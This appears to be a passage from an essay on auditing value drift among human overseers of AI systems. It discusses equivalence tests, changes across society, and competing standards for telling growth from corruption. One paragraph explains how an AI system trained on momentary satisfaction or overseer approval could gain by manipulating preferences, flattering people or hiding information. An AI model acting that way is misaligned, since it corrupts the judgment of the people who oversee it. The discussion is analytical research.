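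Changed expectations can still be wrong. If none of 1,000 outputs was harmful, the true rate of harm is probably below 0.3%. But a system that causes serious harm once in 10,000 outputs would cause none in 1,000 outputs about 90% of the time. An overseer who relaxed because of those 1,000 outputs may have misjudged the risk without changing their values.

Another overseer might approve as many cases as before but start reversing 30% of verdicts instead of 14%. Keswani and colleagues discuss two ways to interpret inconsistent answers about kidney patients. People may not have formed their preferences yet, in which case developers should keep asking before they align a system with the answers. Or people may want to weigh many considerations again each time because so much is at stake, in which case developers could align the system with people's current preferences and point out the inconsistencies.

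Neither fits very well if the overseer used to be consistent. A tired overseer would probably start to make mistakes on clear cases, while one whose standards had become unsettled might waver only on the harder ones. It seems best to report either pattern as a loss of consistency, because neither shows that the person now values something different. The company still needs to know, since the verdicts have become less reliable.

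If half of the overseers became a point stricter and the other half a point more lenient, an equivalence test on the average would probably find no drift. But value drift happens to individuals, and every one of these overseers may have drifted. The total number of approvals might not change, but the outcome of a request would depend more on who reviewed it. The standard deviation of individual changes would rise from about 1.65 to 1.93 points, so the auditor should set a limit for it as well as for the average. A third round would show whether the overseers had drifted or only become more erratic.

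Finally, overseers' views may change along with everyone else's. If the comparison group has moved by the same amount, premise 4 fails, and the auditor has no evidence that working with AI caused the change. But the audit can't rule out that AI changed the whole society, including the overseers. To investigate that, researchers would need to compare places or periods with different amounts of AI use, but these would differ in many other ways too.

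A change in society can also shift a team's judgments without changing any member's mind. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. A team that hires younger overseers could likewise become more lenient about privacy. The auditor can avoid mistaking this for drift by comparing only people who took part in both rounds.

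### Growth or corruption

Premise 5 is the most disputed, because someone has to decide which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two invented examples. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to come to believe them. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see more. Diana, tired and scrolling on the couch, doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she has more energy and wants the nudges.

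Bob's and Diana's cases are mathematically identical in the researchers' model, even though the system seems to have corrupted Bob and helped Diana. Before the change, each person gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being influenced. Afterwards, each gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being influenced. A rule based only on these evaluations must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike.

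The same numbers show why a system might change people's preferences without anyone intending it. If developers train it to maximise people's satisfaction at each moment, it earns 30 points for leaving Bob alone for three rounds and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points for influencing him in every round. Training a system on overseers' approval creates a similar incentive, since the system can earn approval through flattery or by hiding information.

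Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for what an AI system should aim at when preferences can change, and found problems with all of them. Judging by a person's original preferences can lock them into views they would have outgrown. If only their final preferences count, the system is free to change those preferences into ones easier to satisfy. The most cautious standard allows a system to act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. In many situations, the only option under this standard is to do nothing.

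Kanwal and Tran criticise this last standard as too conservative. They think influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so they want to govern it rather than prevent it. One of their conditions is that people later endorse what happened, judging by the preferences they have by then. Bob would meet this condition, so it can't be enough by itself. They combine it with others, including protection against manipulation.

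Carroll and colleagues summarise a similar disagreement about nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge could produce the approval that is supposed to justify it, and proposed requiring people's approval both before and after the nudge.

An auditor could apply Pettigrew's test by asking overseers, before they start work with an AI system, which reasons would justify a change in their standards. An overseer might accept new evidence about risk but not mere familiarity. If that overseer later became more lenient, the auditor could compare their explanation with the earlier list. However, people sometimes learn to appreciate reasons they couldn't have recognised before, and the test would count this growth as drift.

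Another approach is to consider how the persuasion worked. *On the limits of idealized values* discusses the suggestion that persuasion is less legitimate if it would have worked whatever its content. By this test, the influence of a chatbot's selfish advice on everyday dilemmas looks suspicious, because the advice worked just as well without reasons. But the essay points out that people also become attached to their home town largely regardless of which town it is, and few would call that brainwashing.

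The essay also describes an imaginary novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist would see this change as brainwashing before reading the novel and as insight afterwards. Asking what an ideally informed and reflective version of the reader would think doesn't settle which view is right, because somebody has to choose the procedure that produces this ideal version, including whether it involves reading the novel. The essay concludes that idealised selves cannot provide a privileged standard, and that people must decide for themselves which ones to trust.

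If this is right, no audit can show by neutral means that an overseer's values have been corrupted. The auditor can still measure how long a change lasts, which direction it takes and whether exposure to AI caused it. For example, an audit might find that overseers randomly assigned to an AI tool became 0.4 points more lenient about privacy than the others, and that the gap remained three months after they stopped using it. People who disagree about whether the change is growth could accept the finding, and a company could use it to decide whether to keep the tool.

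This reply shows that the measurements are still usable, but the full inference also depends on premise 5, which still requires a value judgment. An auditor who reports value drift should therefore state which test of endorsement the overseers failed and who chose it. Without such a test, the auditor can report a lasting change caused by AI and leave open whether it is drift.

Treating every lasting change caused by AI as drift could do harm. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. If a company retrained or replaced every overseer whose standards changed, it would prevent legitimate changes as well as illegitimate ones.

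Keswani and colleagues face the same choice when deciding which changes an AI system should follow. If participants relied on fewer features of the patients because they were tired, the researchers think there is a case for ignoring the later answers, since developers want the judgments people make when they consider all the information. If participants had worked out what mattered to them, the system should follow the later answers. To find out which happened, the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. An auditor should ask for reasons in every round, because an explanation an overseer gives at the time is better evidence than one reconstructed after the auditor has found a change.
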